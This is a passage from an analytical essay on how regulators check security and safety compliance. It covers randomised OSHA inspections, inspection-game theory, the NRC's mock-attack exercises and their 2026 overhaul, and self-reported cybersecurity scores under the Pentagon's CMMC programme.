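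Choosing sites by lot would also make another of DCSA's figures easier to interpret. Officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is delayed. If that growth compounds, a facility reviewed two years late would have about two to six times as many. But DCSA chooses which reviews to delay. The figure understates the effect of delay if DCSA tends to postpone reviews of well-run facilities, and overstates it if evasive contractors tend to get their reviews postponed.

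Writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, Adam Finkel argued that when the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose sites by injury rate alone, it visited many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that turned out to be fully compliant. He argued that it also missed firms that reported few injuries because their reports were wrong or because their dangerous conditions had not yet hurt anyone. In *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013), Finkel proposed a check that does not depend on where inspectors have been. He planned to count how many of the fatal accidents from 2010 to 2012 happened at firms that OSHA could have inspected in 2008 and 2009 but did not.

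### Visits an operator cannot predict

A site's condition may also depend on whether its operator expects a visit. An operator who knows the date can lock the storeroom for the inspection and leave it open again afterwards. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces an operator who would gain by breaking the rules. Avenhaus (2004) writes in *Applications of Inspection Games* that the inspector wants above all to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as early as possible and with the highest possible probability.

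A simple version has one site and one year. Say that following the rules costs the operator $20,000 and that the penalty for being caught is $100,000. An inspector who visits always notices a violation. If the chance of a visit is *p*, an operator who breaks the rules expects to lose *p* × $100,000. This equals the cost of complying when

*p* = cost of complying ÷ penalty = 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20 per cent

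Below 20 per cent it pays to break the rules, and above 20 per cent it pays to follow them.

Suppose an inspector's visit costs $5,000 and stops any violation, while an unstopped violation does $250,000 of harm. If the operator breaks the rules with probability *q*, skipping the visit leads to an average of *q* × $250,000 in harm. That equals the cost of a visit when *q* is 2 per cent.

No fixed choice by either side is stable. If the inspector always came, the operator would comply and the visits would be wasted. If the inspector then stopped coming, the operator would stop complying. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, the inspector visits with a probability of 20 per cent and the operator breaks the rules with a probability of 2 per cent. Doubling the penalty would halve the equilibrium inspection rate but leave the violation rate at 2 per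 cent, because that rate depends only on the inspector's costs.

The inspector can do better by making a public commitment, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call leadership in their survey of the field, *Inspection games*. If the inspector announces a 21 per cent chance of a visit each year, without revealing the date, and keeps to it, the operator's best response is to comply every time. The inspector's average cost falls from $5,000 a year in the equilibrium to $1,050. The commitment is hard to keep because every visit then finds a compliant site, which makes visits look easy to cut from the budget.

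A fixed schedule loses this advantage. A visit every fifth year is also a 20 per cent rate, but an operator who knows the schedule can comply only in that year, spending $20,000 over five years instead of $100,000 and breaking the rules in the other four. Any rule that exempts recently visited sites creates a similar but shorter safe period. OSHA's main programme of targeted inspections left out workplaces it had fully inspected in the previous two years, and later three. This spreads visits more widely, but operators know they can relax after an inspection.

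The required inspection rate also rises if inspectors miss violations. If they notice only half, the operator in the example has to face a 40 per cent chance of a visit. If complying costs more than the expected penalty even when a visit is certain, no inspection rate is high enough.

DCSA's 4,634 reviews give the average facility about a 37 per cent chance of a review each year, so the penalty would have to exceed 2.7 times the cost of complying to deter lapses. Each of the centre's 5,000 facilities had a 2 per cent chance of getting one of its 100 remote reviews, which would require a penalty 50 times the cost, although regional staff also reviewed some of them. DCSA can suspend or revoke a facility's clearance, and the contractor could then lose all its classified business. But a contractor rated satisfactory or better gets a letter about its vulnerabilities and a chance to fix them. The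 penalty for such lapses is little more than the cost of the repair the contractor had put off, so under the game's assumptions some contractors will wait for the inspector.

Real operators may not calculate like this, and many faults come from ignorance or neglect. Inspectors can get those faults corrected by pointing them out. Participants in six of GAO's focus groups said that regular contact with contractors outside formal reviews reduced risk. Evidence can show whether inspections work mainly by threat or by correcting the faults inspectors find.

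### What randomised inspections did for workplace safety

The best evidence comes from workplace safety, because employers and insurers record injuries whether or not an inspector visits. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 others, each from the same industry and part of the state as its counterpart and as close as possible to it in size.

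Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26 per cent. The decline lasted at least five years. Inspected firms were about as likely to survive as the others, and inspections had no detectable effect on their jobs, pay or sales.

Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress, explained why ordinary comparisons mislead. Inspectors often go to workplaces that have just had an accident. These workplaces have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look harmful, but their injury rates usually fall after a bad spell, which makes inspections look effective. Injury logs are also misleading because inspectors often order firms to keep fuller ones. After OSHA fined a few large plants heavily for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturers reported more than doubled. Levine's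 study therefore used insurance claims instead of the logs.

The study's evidence is slightly weaker than its title suggests. The regulator chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not know the full list it chose from, so they had to build the comparison group by matching. A US Department of Labor review therefore rated the study's causal evidence as moderate, though it noted that the two groups had similar trends before the inspections.

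*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses a lottery to estimate how OSHA inspections affect injuries. Each year OSHA listed about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and about 7,000 with the next highest. Local offices that could not inspect every workplace on a list entered the number they could manage into OSHA's software, which picked that many at random. Between 2001 and 2010, the lottery covered about 16,000 listings, counting a workplace again each time it reappeared. The average inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction.

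Other estimates from the same lottery are smaller. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that being chosen for inspection cut serious injuries by 3 per cent over four years, and that an actual inspection cut them by 4 per cent, with a p-value of 0.07. The researchers had specified that analysis in advance. One reason for the gap is that, within four years, OSHA had inspected only 78 per cent of the workplaces it chose and had also inspected 28 per cent of those it didn't. This dilutes any simple comparison, and the 9 per cent figure appears to allow for it. The evidence that inspections reduce injuries is good, but the size of the effect is less certain than the matching 9 per cent figures from the two studies suggest.

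The lottery study also tested whether the threat of inspection alone reduces injuries. Workplaces just above the cutoff for a list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Among workplaces that OSHA did not go on to inspect, Johnson and colleagues found no difference in later injuries between the two sides of the cutoff. Their most precise comparison rules out a reduction of more than about 4 per cent. This may not count against the inspection game, because operators could not respond to odds they did not know. OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs changed from year to year. The result suggests that a secret ranking has little deterrent effect, but it does not show what an announced inspection rate would do.

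### Targeting by prediction

OSHA had ranked workplaces by injury rates that were two years old. Johnson and colleagues used the lottery results to train models that predicted how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection and how many an inspection would prevent. They estimated that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by sending inspectors where they would prevent the most. Sending them where the most injuries were likely would have done nearly as well. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson and colleagues put the gain at up to 16,000 injuries over the decade.

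These gains are simulated, and no agency had tried the new rankings. To test whether OSHA could have made the predictions at the time, the researchers trained models only on data from 2001 to 2006. These models identified workplaces in the later lists where being chosen for inspection averted about 0.8 serious injuries a year, compared with nearly 1.0 for models trained on the whole decade. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

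Both kinds of prediction still require random visits. The models could estimate what an inspection prevents only because OSHA's software had chosen workplaces partly at random. OSHA also guarded against gaps in its data by adding to its lists each year some workplaces that had ignored its injury survey or reported very few injuries. DCSA could do the same with facilities that never report a violation.

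### When nobody sees the harm

A security regulator cannot simply copy OSHA's method, because it has no equivalent of the injury count. Workplaces in the lottery that were not chosen for inspection averaged 4.6 serious injuries a year. DCSA's 815 violations come to one for every 15 facilities, and most are lapses that a contractor noticed and chose to report. The researchers could check their models at workplaces that OSHA never visited, because those workplaces' injuries came to light later, but a loss at a contractor that nobody reviews may never be discovered.

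Reported violations would also be a poor way to judge whether reviews work, because they could rise as security improved. A good review may teach a contractor to recognise and report its own data spills, just as OSHA's fines led factories to report more injuries.

Past losses are a weaker guide to future ones in security than in workplace safety, because attackers can respond to inspection patterns and workplace hazards don't. A foreign intelligence service may well look for the contractor that hasn't had a review in five years. Preventing the largest number of incidents may also be the wrong goal if many facilities hold the same secret, since a single theft could expose it.

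DCSA cannot review every facility that is due, but it could still take a group with similar risk scores and choose by lottery which ones to review this year and which to leave until next year. If it then reviewed the whole group in the second year, the difference in vulnerabilities between the two halves would show how much a review improves a facility and how fast an unreviewed one gets worse. The main extra cost would be the repeat visits. The comparison would miss any weaknesses that reviewers routinely overlook.

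## What do simulated attacks reveal, and who should run them?

Like DCSA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, cannot judge security by counting losses, because no attacker has ever caused a meltdown at a plant it licenses. Instead, it stages attacks in which a trained team with simulated weapons tries to fight its way to a reactor's safety equipment while the plant's own guards try to stop it.

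### Interrupting the attack and winning the fight

Guards can fail by arriving too late or by arriving in time and losing. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a course taught by Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, treats these separately. Interruption means that, before the attackers finish, enough guards arrive to make them stop and fight. Neutralisation means that the guards then win, whether the attackers surrender, flee or die.

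chance of stopping the attack = chance of interruption × chance of neutralisation once interrupted

Suppose one of the 100 storerooms holds something valuable enough to justify armed guards, who need 180 seconds to reach it after an alarm. Thieves need 240 seconds to get from the fence to the contents of the safe. For simplicity, suppose any alarm sounds at the start of a step in the break-in.

| Step | Time it takes | Chance of detection | Time left when the step begins |
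|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 10 seconds | 30% | 240 seconds |
| Cross the yard | 20 seconds | 10% | 230 seconds |
| Force the outer door | 60 seconds | 60% | 210 seconds |
| Cut through the storeroom wall | 120 seconds | 90% | 150 seconds |
| Open the safe | 30 seconds | 95% | 30 seconds |

Only an alarm in the first three steps gives the guards the 180 seconds they need. The chance that the thieves get through all three unnoticed is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 25 per cent, so the guards interrupt about 75 per cent of attacks. If they win 80 per cent of the fights that follow, they stop 0.75 × 0.8, or 60 per cent, of all attacks.

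The outer door is the critical detection point, the last place where an alarm gives the guards enough time to stop an attack. The sensors on the storeroom wall and the safe are the best on the site, but they trigger too late to add to the 75 per cent of attacks stopped. If the guards took 215 seconds to respond, an alarm at the outer door would also come too late, and they would stop only 30 per cent of attacks. If they took 140 seconds, the alarm on the storeroom wall would come early enough, and they would stop 78 per cent. An auditor who tested every sensor but never timed the guards could not tell these cases apart.

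A site usually has many routes to the target. Analysts score the whole site by its worst-defended route because they assume attackers will find it.

Some of these inputs come from tests and others from judgement. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2015), analysts estimate detection from performance tests, and response times from exercises combined with modelling. According to the 2007 course, analysts should replace its typical delay times for doors and fences with figures for their own site. The guards' chance of winning the fight is the least certain input, since it may come from experts, simple calculations, computer simulations or mock attacks. Snell (2014), in slides for a Sandia course, takes it from a table in which ten guards beat seven attackers 90 per cent of the time and four guards beat them 6 per cent of the time. But analysts should count only guards who match the attackers'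 capabilities and actually fight, and nobody knows that number beforehand.

Some evaluators avoid false precision by rating each input in words, from "very low" to "very high", and taking the lowest rating as the result, but Snell warns that this can mislead. If detection, interruption and neutralisation each have a 55 per cent chance, all three rate "medium", and so does the system. Multiplying the three chances gives 17 per cent, which is "very low" on the same scale.

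The 2007 course uses this multiplication for teaching, but describes estimating the two chances in separate models and multiplying them as a "now-discredited" method. One likely reason is that the two chances are linked, because guards who arrive with a minute to spare can take better positions than guards who arrive at the last second. Snell's slides show a refinement in which each detection point has its own chance that the guards win. If the storeroom's guards win 90 per cent of fights after an alarm at the fence or in the yard, but only 50 per cent after one at the outer door, they stop 52 per cent of attacks instead of 60. The course's preferred method is to play out a detailed attack from beginning to end, on a tabletop, in a computer or with people.

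### How the NRC stages an attack

The United States has 55 operating nuclear plants with 94 reactors, and the NRC also oversees two fuel facilities that handle highly enriched uranium. Each site must be able to defeat the attackers described in a design basis threat. Power plants must prevent sabotage that would release radiation, and the fuel facilities must also prevent theft. Since 2005 the law has required the NRC to evaluate each site's security at least every three years, include force-on-force exercises, and mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

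In 2025, the inspection took two weeks on site, according to background notes that NRC staff wrote for the agency's commissioners. In the first week, inspectors toured the plant, studied its written defence plan and tried out attacks in tabletop drills. They then designed scenarios, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command, to probe the weaknesses they had noticed. The mock attackers turned each scenario into a detailed plan, which the inspectors approved.

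The plant then had two weeks to prepare instructions for the exercise's referees and to challenge anything it thought unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. Some staff had to see the attack plan to do this, so a fair test presumably depended on their keeping it from the guards defending the plant in the exercise.

In the second week on site, the attackers tried to reach a target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause significant damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. Both sides used blank-firing weapons and laser equipment that registers hits. One group of guards fought the attackers while the normal shift continued to protect the plant. Each inspection normally had two exercises. Inspectors then assessed how the guards had fought and whether the plant had identified its own mistakes.

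NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* defines four possible outcomes and gives the results for 2025.

| Outcome | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The plant carried out its approved defence plan effectively | 30 |
| Marginal | The guards saved part of the target set, but the attackers "destroyed" some of it before the guards stopped them | 1 |
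| Ineffective | The plant did not carry out its defence plan effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | An anomaly skewed the result so badly that inspectors could not determine the outcome, for example because the referees failed or the guards won with tactics outside their plan or training | 0 |

These 33 exercises took place during 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel facility. Bad weather prevented two more exercises, and a lapse in federal funding prevented a third.

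Overall, 91 per cent of exercises were effective. The record was much worse in the 1990s. Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that 27 of those tested had failed to stop the mock attackers, although owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The improvement since then is probably real, because the NRC assumed a larger attacking force after the attacks of September 2001. Lyman says that 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year. The NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 through 2025, which is close to 5 per cent at about 18 inspections a year.

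The results of simulated attacks are a better guide to the industry than to any one plant. Guards who would lose one attack in five would still win two independent exercises in a row 64 per cent of the time.

### Why losing counts as a minor fault

The NRC uses these results in its Reactor Oversight Process, which grades power plants on performance indicators and inspection findings. Plants report the indicators every quarter, and inspectors check the figures. The only security indicator is the availability of a plant's intrusion detection systems. It is a useful check on maintenance, but it does not measure how often a working sensor detects an intruder, how fast the guards arrive or whether they defeat the intruder.

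The NRC colour-codes inspectors' findings by significance, from Green (very low) through White (low to moderate) and Yellow (substantial) to Red (high). It then uses an action matrix to set its response, based on the number and significance of a plant's findings and on the plant's indicator results. A Green finding needs no further action once the plant has corrected the fault, while more serious findings can lead to extra inspections or an order to shut down. The public can see whether a plant has a security finding above Green, but the NRC withholds the details to keep them from potential attackers. The two fuel facilities are outside this system and have neither coloured findings nor indicators.

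All eight ineffective exercises since 2018 led to Green findings, meaning "very low significance". This was automatic under NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. It defines an exercise as ineffective if the attackers simulated destroying or compromising every component of the target set. In a real attack, that would probably have led to significant core damage, so "very low" is a strange rating.

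The grade is low partly because a mock attack harms nobody and the rules required the NRC to review the plant's corrections and run another exercise. Pauses and simulations can also distort the result, as the NRC staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) points out. But if every loss is Green, the colour doesn't show whether a plant nearly won or its defence collapsed within minutes. It is best read as an instruction about follow-up, not as an estimate of how likely a real attack is to succeed. The 2025 totals list 57 Green findings and none above Green, without showing that two of the 57 were for exercises that the defenders lost.

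The number of findings is also hard to interpret. The NRC made 64 findings in 162 security inspections in 2025, 48 per cent fewer findings than in 2024, when it completed 180 inspections. From June 2025, its inspectors carried out only the minimum number of checks each procedure required. The NRC attributes the fall partly to its own change of approach, so the lower number is weak evidence that plants became more secure.

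### What the NRC changed in 2026

The February staff paper proposed a much smaller inspection programme, in response to a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order that told the NRC to work more efficiently. Two new procedures would replace eight of the 11 security inspection procedures and cover their most important elements. Inspectors who already work at each plant would watch daily security operations, and specialists from regional offices would check a sample of areas such as access control and guard training. The cybersecurity and force-on-force procedures would remain, for a total of four, plus one on accounting for nuclear material that would apply only when needed.

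The staff estimated that total security inspection time would fall from 287 hours a year per plant to between 149 and 170, with the force-on-force portion falling from 131 hours to between 48 and 69. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) mistakenly gives the totals as force-on-force hours.

Cybersecurity inspections now take place every three years instead of every two. Their record makes the cut awkward to justify, since they produced 41 of the 61 findings at power plants in 2025. NRC staff argued that a fairly new requirement could be expected to produce many findings and that compliance had improved, but acknowledged that the NRC might find faults later if plants did not find them first. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) judged the programme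 fundamentally robust, but noted that inspectors had identified hundreds of deficiencies in two cycles and that the number of inspections would fall from 27 a year to 19.

The commissioners approved most of the plan in April but changed the part on mock attacks (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). The staff had wanted two NRC-run exercises in a single visit, partly because one exercise may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. The commissioners kept one, along with a separate NRC inspection of an exercise run by the plant. They asked the staff to consider using fewer inspectors and more technology to observe the plant's exercise.

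They also let plants write the scenarios for NRC-run exercises. The NRC chooses the target sets, the directions of attack and the attackers' attributes, and it must approve the finished scenarios. Losing an exercise no longer counts as a finding, and the labels "effective" and "ineffective" will be dropped. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC will stop running exercises and will instead observe a single exercise that the plant conducts. The staff must present a plan for this change by June 2028.

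Two further changes did not need the commissioners' approval. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, is developing a scoring method that limits how many features of the design basis threat a scenario can combine. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists a closed meeting with NEI about it in April. The staff also plan to stop simulating some tactics they consider impractical to stage fairly, such as entry through unattended openings (narrow passages across a security boundary). Other inspections will check these openings for weaknesses. The NRC issued the new force-on-force procedure in June (NRC, 2026).

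### The case for operator-run exercises, and against

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) argues that the agency can keep its inspection goals at about half the cost by concentrating on what matters most to security. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that plants know their own buildings better than the regulator does, so their involvement will make scenarios more realistic. He also expects both sides to learn more once nobody is trying to avoid a failing grade. NRC staff had found that grades encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over scenarios. They compared the new approach to emergency drills at nuclear plants, for which operators already write the scenarios.

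The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) quotes Lyman's objection that the new exercises will be a "stage-managed event", with an unacceptable potential for conflicts of interest. Lyman argues that they will also violate the 2005 law. The industry proposed something similar around 2000, with plants running the exercises and the NRC observing. David Orrik, the head of the NRC's testing team, called it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". By Lyman's account, the NRC was on track to accept the proposal until the September 2001 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular. Lyman adds that the staff did not offer the commissioners the option they chose for after 2028, and the February paper indeed doesn't include it.

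The law is less clear than Lyman suggests. The requirement that the commission "shall conduct" evaluations that include mock attacks supports Lyman's objection, but the law also lets the commission decide what mitigation of conflicts is necessary and appropriate. According to Oil & Gas 360's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*, the NRC said plants would conduct the exercises with independent agency oversight.

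The best evidence on independence comes from the NRC's own background notes, which list three safeguards against conflicts of interest: independent mock attackers, standard laser equipment supplied by the NRC, and scenarios that the NRC writes with little input from the plant. None of these applies when a plant runs its own exercise. The equipment matters because the lasers help decide who has been "shot", and NRC staff found that plants' own equipment varied too much in safety and capability to use in NRC-run exercises.

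The two mock attack teams were already not fully independent, since NEI manages one and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other, although NRC inspectors and special-forces advisers oversee both. The arrangement before September 2001 was worse. A plant's attackers often included its own security officers, and according to an NRC fact sheet, drawing attackers from such varied sources caused inconsistencies.

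Plants already run their own exercises every year, and these can be excellent training. That is a good reason to let operators run most exercises, but not to stop measuring the results. NRC staff wrote that exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors could not easily see in security plans. For example, watching guards fight led the NRC to advise plants on moving and identifying targets so that guards would be less likely to shoot each other. Without outcome labels, the NRC will no longer give Congress a count of lost exercises, and outsiders will be unable to tell whether the switch to operators has made the tests easier.

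The NRC could keep most of the savings and still check the plants' own results. It could record whether the attackers destroyed the target set, without penalising the plant. Each year it could also choose a few plants at random and run the exercise itself, with its own scenario and independent attackers. If plants won nearly every exercise they ran but lost one in ten of the NRC's, the NRC would need to discount the plants' own results heavily.

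### What a pass leaves out

Even an independent exercise is better evidence of how well guards can perform than of how they perform on an ordinary night, because the plant knows when it will happen and inspectors have walked the site a few weeks earlier. Some warning is necessary, because guards with live weapons might shoot a mock attacker they weren't expecting. Smaller tests need less warning. For example, the operator of the guarded storeroom could set off an alarm without notice and time the response, which would check one of the most important inputs in the calculation.

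At US airports, undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general try, without warning, to carry simulated weapons or explosives past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners. The Washington Times (2015) reported that after tests at eight airports, the inspector general said, "We found layers of security simply missing." Kerley and Cook (2017) reported in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time, and a source said that a failure rate of 80 per cent was "in the ballpark".

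These failure rates are far above those at nuclear plants, and covert tests at federal buildings and veterans' hospitals also had poor results. The comparison is loose because spotting one hidden item in a long queue is different from repelling an armed assault, but lack of warning may explain part of the gap. The airport tests are also much harder for outsiders to follow. GAO's *Aviation Security* omits the results of TSA's own covert tests because TSA considers them classified or sensitive, and the 2017 figures came from an anonymous source. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that a classified inspector general audit had raised serious concerns about screening, and that the agency had not responded five months later.

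An exercise also covers only part of what a real attacker might do. The design basis threat sets the outer limit, and Lyman notes that the NRC never required plants to defend against air attack by jets or drones. The scoring method and the untested tactics narrow the range further. These limits matter because the weakest route determines a site's score, and attackers may choose one that is hard to simulate. The NRC runs an exercise at each plant only once every three years, so guards may have left or changed their habits long before the next one.

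A loss in a fair exercise proves that the plant has a gap, while a win shows only that the guards could stop that attack on that day. Herley described the same asymmetry in computer security and drew a further conclusion, which Schneier reproduces in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*. Evidence can disprove a claim that a set of defences is sufficient, but not a claim that a defence is necessary, so requirements can only increase. This argument favours the NRC, because a regulator that waits for proof that a requirement is unnecessary will never remove one.

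The tendency to add security measures but never remove them is weaker when the claim that a measure is necessary names an attacker. If a plant removes a guard post and its guards keep beating the attackers in the design basis threat on varied routes, that is evidence that the post was not necessary against those attackers. By the reasoning in *Guarantees in Security*, which borrows from the philosophy of science, a lost exercise is a useful counterexample because the plant can revise its defence plan and the attackers can try again. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, are more cautious about such borrowing, having found little agreement on what "scientific" means in security research.

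To find cases where security fails, a simulated attack needs attackers who want to win and can choose a plan the defenders would dislike. A plant that writes the scenario and supplies the attackers has little reason to look for an attack that would defeat it.

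## How far can self-assessments and paid auditors be trusted?

A government inspector watches when a nuclear plant runs its own mock attack, but companies that keep sensitive Pentagon information on their computers often rate their own security with no observer. They send the Defense Department a score and affirm that it is accurate. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) puts the number of companies that supply the department at about 200,000.

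The US Defense Department, now called the War Department, set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check contractors' ratings of their own cybersecurity. Outside assessors were due to start checking many contractors in November 2026, but the department suspended that step in July 2026, so it still relies mainly on the contractors' own ratings.

### A score out of 110

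The information at stake is mostly "controlled unclassified information", such as engineering drawings, which companies must protect even though it is not secret. Contractors that hold it must meet 110 requirements from a NIST standard, such as staff training and two-factor login. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. The possible deductions total 313, so scores run from −203 to 110. A firm that misses ten requirements could score anywhere from 60 to 100. Contractors post their scores in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. The pass mark for the middle level of CMMC is 88, according to Summit 7's *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review*.

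The scoring method dates from November 2019, according to slides by DIBCAC (2020), the department's own assessment centre. It assigned each score a confidence level based on how the assessor had reached it. A contractor's self-assessment earned low confidence. A score earned medium confidence if government assessors had reviewed the contractor's documents and discussed them with its staff. High confidence required the assessors to verify the safeguards themselves, by examining evidence and watching demonstrations. Buyers could therefore tell whether a score of 104 came from a self-assessment or an inspection. According to a vendor's article, *Think Your SPRS Score Is Solid?*, a later overhaul of procurement rules removed the separate self-assessment requirement, and the database now records CMMC results.

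CMMC ties the kind of assessment to the sensitivity of the information.

| CMMC level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses, under the full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, if the information is defence-related, an outside firm, every three years |
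| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 110 plus 24 | An outside firm, then DIBCAC, every three years |

At Levels 2 and 3 the company must also affirm every year that it still complies. Outside assessors check this claim once every three years, so the affirmations in the other two years are self-assessments.

### Scores before and after inspection

The most useful evidence would be pairs of scores for the same firms, one self-reported and one from an inspector, but the public record offers little beyond single cases. The most extreme is MORSE Corp, a contractor that gave itself 104 when an outside review put the figure at −142. It paid $4.6 million to settle, according to DTC Today's *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression*. A whistleblower brought the case, so it doesn't show how inaccurate scores usually are.

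Inspectors' reviews are less dramatic and somewhat more representative. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 review in which the department's inspector general found that all ten research contractors it examined violated the NIST standards. Missing a single requirement counts as a violation, though, so their networks were not necessarily all insecure. *What is SPRS?*, from the security vendor RADICL, gives an average score of "well below 50" for the company's new clients at their first assessment. Firms that hire such a vendor probably need more help than most, and the vendor benefits if other firms think they do too.

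The same caution applies to the largest recent survey. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissioned Merrill Research to question 302 defence contractors in May 2026. MeriTalk reported that the average score was below zero from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 33 in 2025 and 51 in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of firms submitting scores that were extremely or very confident in their score's accuracy fell from 89 to 65 per cent.

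Some contractors may be inflating their scores to win work. But confidence could also fall because firms now understand the requirements better and see that their old answers were too generous, which would be progress. The survey can't separate these explanations. Only 67 per cent of respondents had submitted a score. Without assumptions about the rest, the average for all 302 could be anywhere from about −33 to 70, and even 70 is below the pass mark.

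Among contractors in the survey that had already undergone an outside assessment, 63 per cent said they passed at the first attempt. Nearly all had paid a consultant or service provider to help them prepare, and presumably few booked an assessment expecting to fail. So more than a third seem to have mistakenly thought they were ready.

### Why the Pentagon suspended outside assessments

Phase 1 of CMMC, which requires self-assessments, began on 10 November 2025. Phase 2, due to start a year later, would have required many Level 2 contractors to pass an outside assessment before they could win covered contracts. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 and all later phases. The official announcement, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026), gave three main reasons: the costs were prohibitive, the burden was driving small firms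 out of defence work, and there were too few assessors to meet the deadline. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, went further in the memo ordering the suspension, calling the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*).

Assessors were in short supply. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. If those assessors worked in teams of three and each team finished an assessment every fortnight, they would complete roughly 16,000 in a three-year cycle, enough for 8 per cent of the department's suppliers. Most suppliers would never need such an assessment, but GAO criticised the department for not having planned for a shortfall. Officials had intended to issue waivers if one occurred, and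 GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of verification.

The cost argument is weaker, because it mixes the cost of being secure with the cost of proving it. The department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. If the two kinds of firm are otherwise similar, about two-thirds of the expense remains without the outside assessor. The Pentagon had earlier estimated that a small firm's initial outside assessment would cost about $102,000, of which about $31,000 would go to the assessor. As CSIS points out, that figure excludes the safeguards themselves, because contractors have been required to have them since 2017. Most of a half-million-dollar bill in 2026 may therefore be for work the firm had already promised to do.

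Davies later raised a different objection. She told a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security" and described compliance as a check at a single point in time, MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reported. She is right that the two differ, but the department kept self-assessments, which are also checks at a single point in time and are made by someone with a stake in the result.

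A task force had 60 days to review the programme. Before that period ended, a memo of 3 September turned the pause into a binding instruction to remove outside assessments from solicitations and contracts. Davies said that the review drew more than 1,100 written responses and that over half favoured a pause and some reform. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. The security firm Hive Systems lists them in *CMMC Pause*, its summary of that reporting. The short-term steps include more consistent guidance for assessors and clearer marking of the information that needs protection. The medium-term steps include accepting work that firms have done under other security frameworks and moving to the 2024 edition of the NIST standard. The task force also discussed restarting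 Phase 2 in a narrower form.

The department had approved none of these options. The pause was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee. One witness, whose five-person company had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs, said the task force had concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of firms facing such costs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That seems the most promising idea, because if fewer companies hold sensitive drawings, a small corps of assessors can check a larger share of those that do.

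Some outside assessment will continue despite the pause in CMMC Phase 2, because large contractors can demand it of their suppliers. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that only 23 per cent of prime contractors in a summer survey said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirement for subcontractors. The survey was run by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments.

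### Who checks the assessors?

The outside assessors would have needed checking too. A private body called the Cyber AB authorises them, under a contract for which the Pentagon pays nothing. Firms applying for authorisation must meet 12 requirements, including paying the Cyber AB an application fee and an activation fee. Contractors then pay the firms that assess them, so both the assessment firms and the Cyber AB receive money from the organisations they judge.

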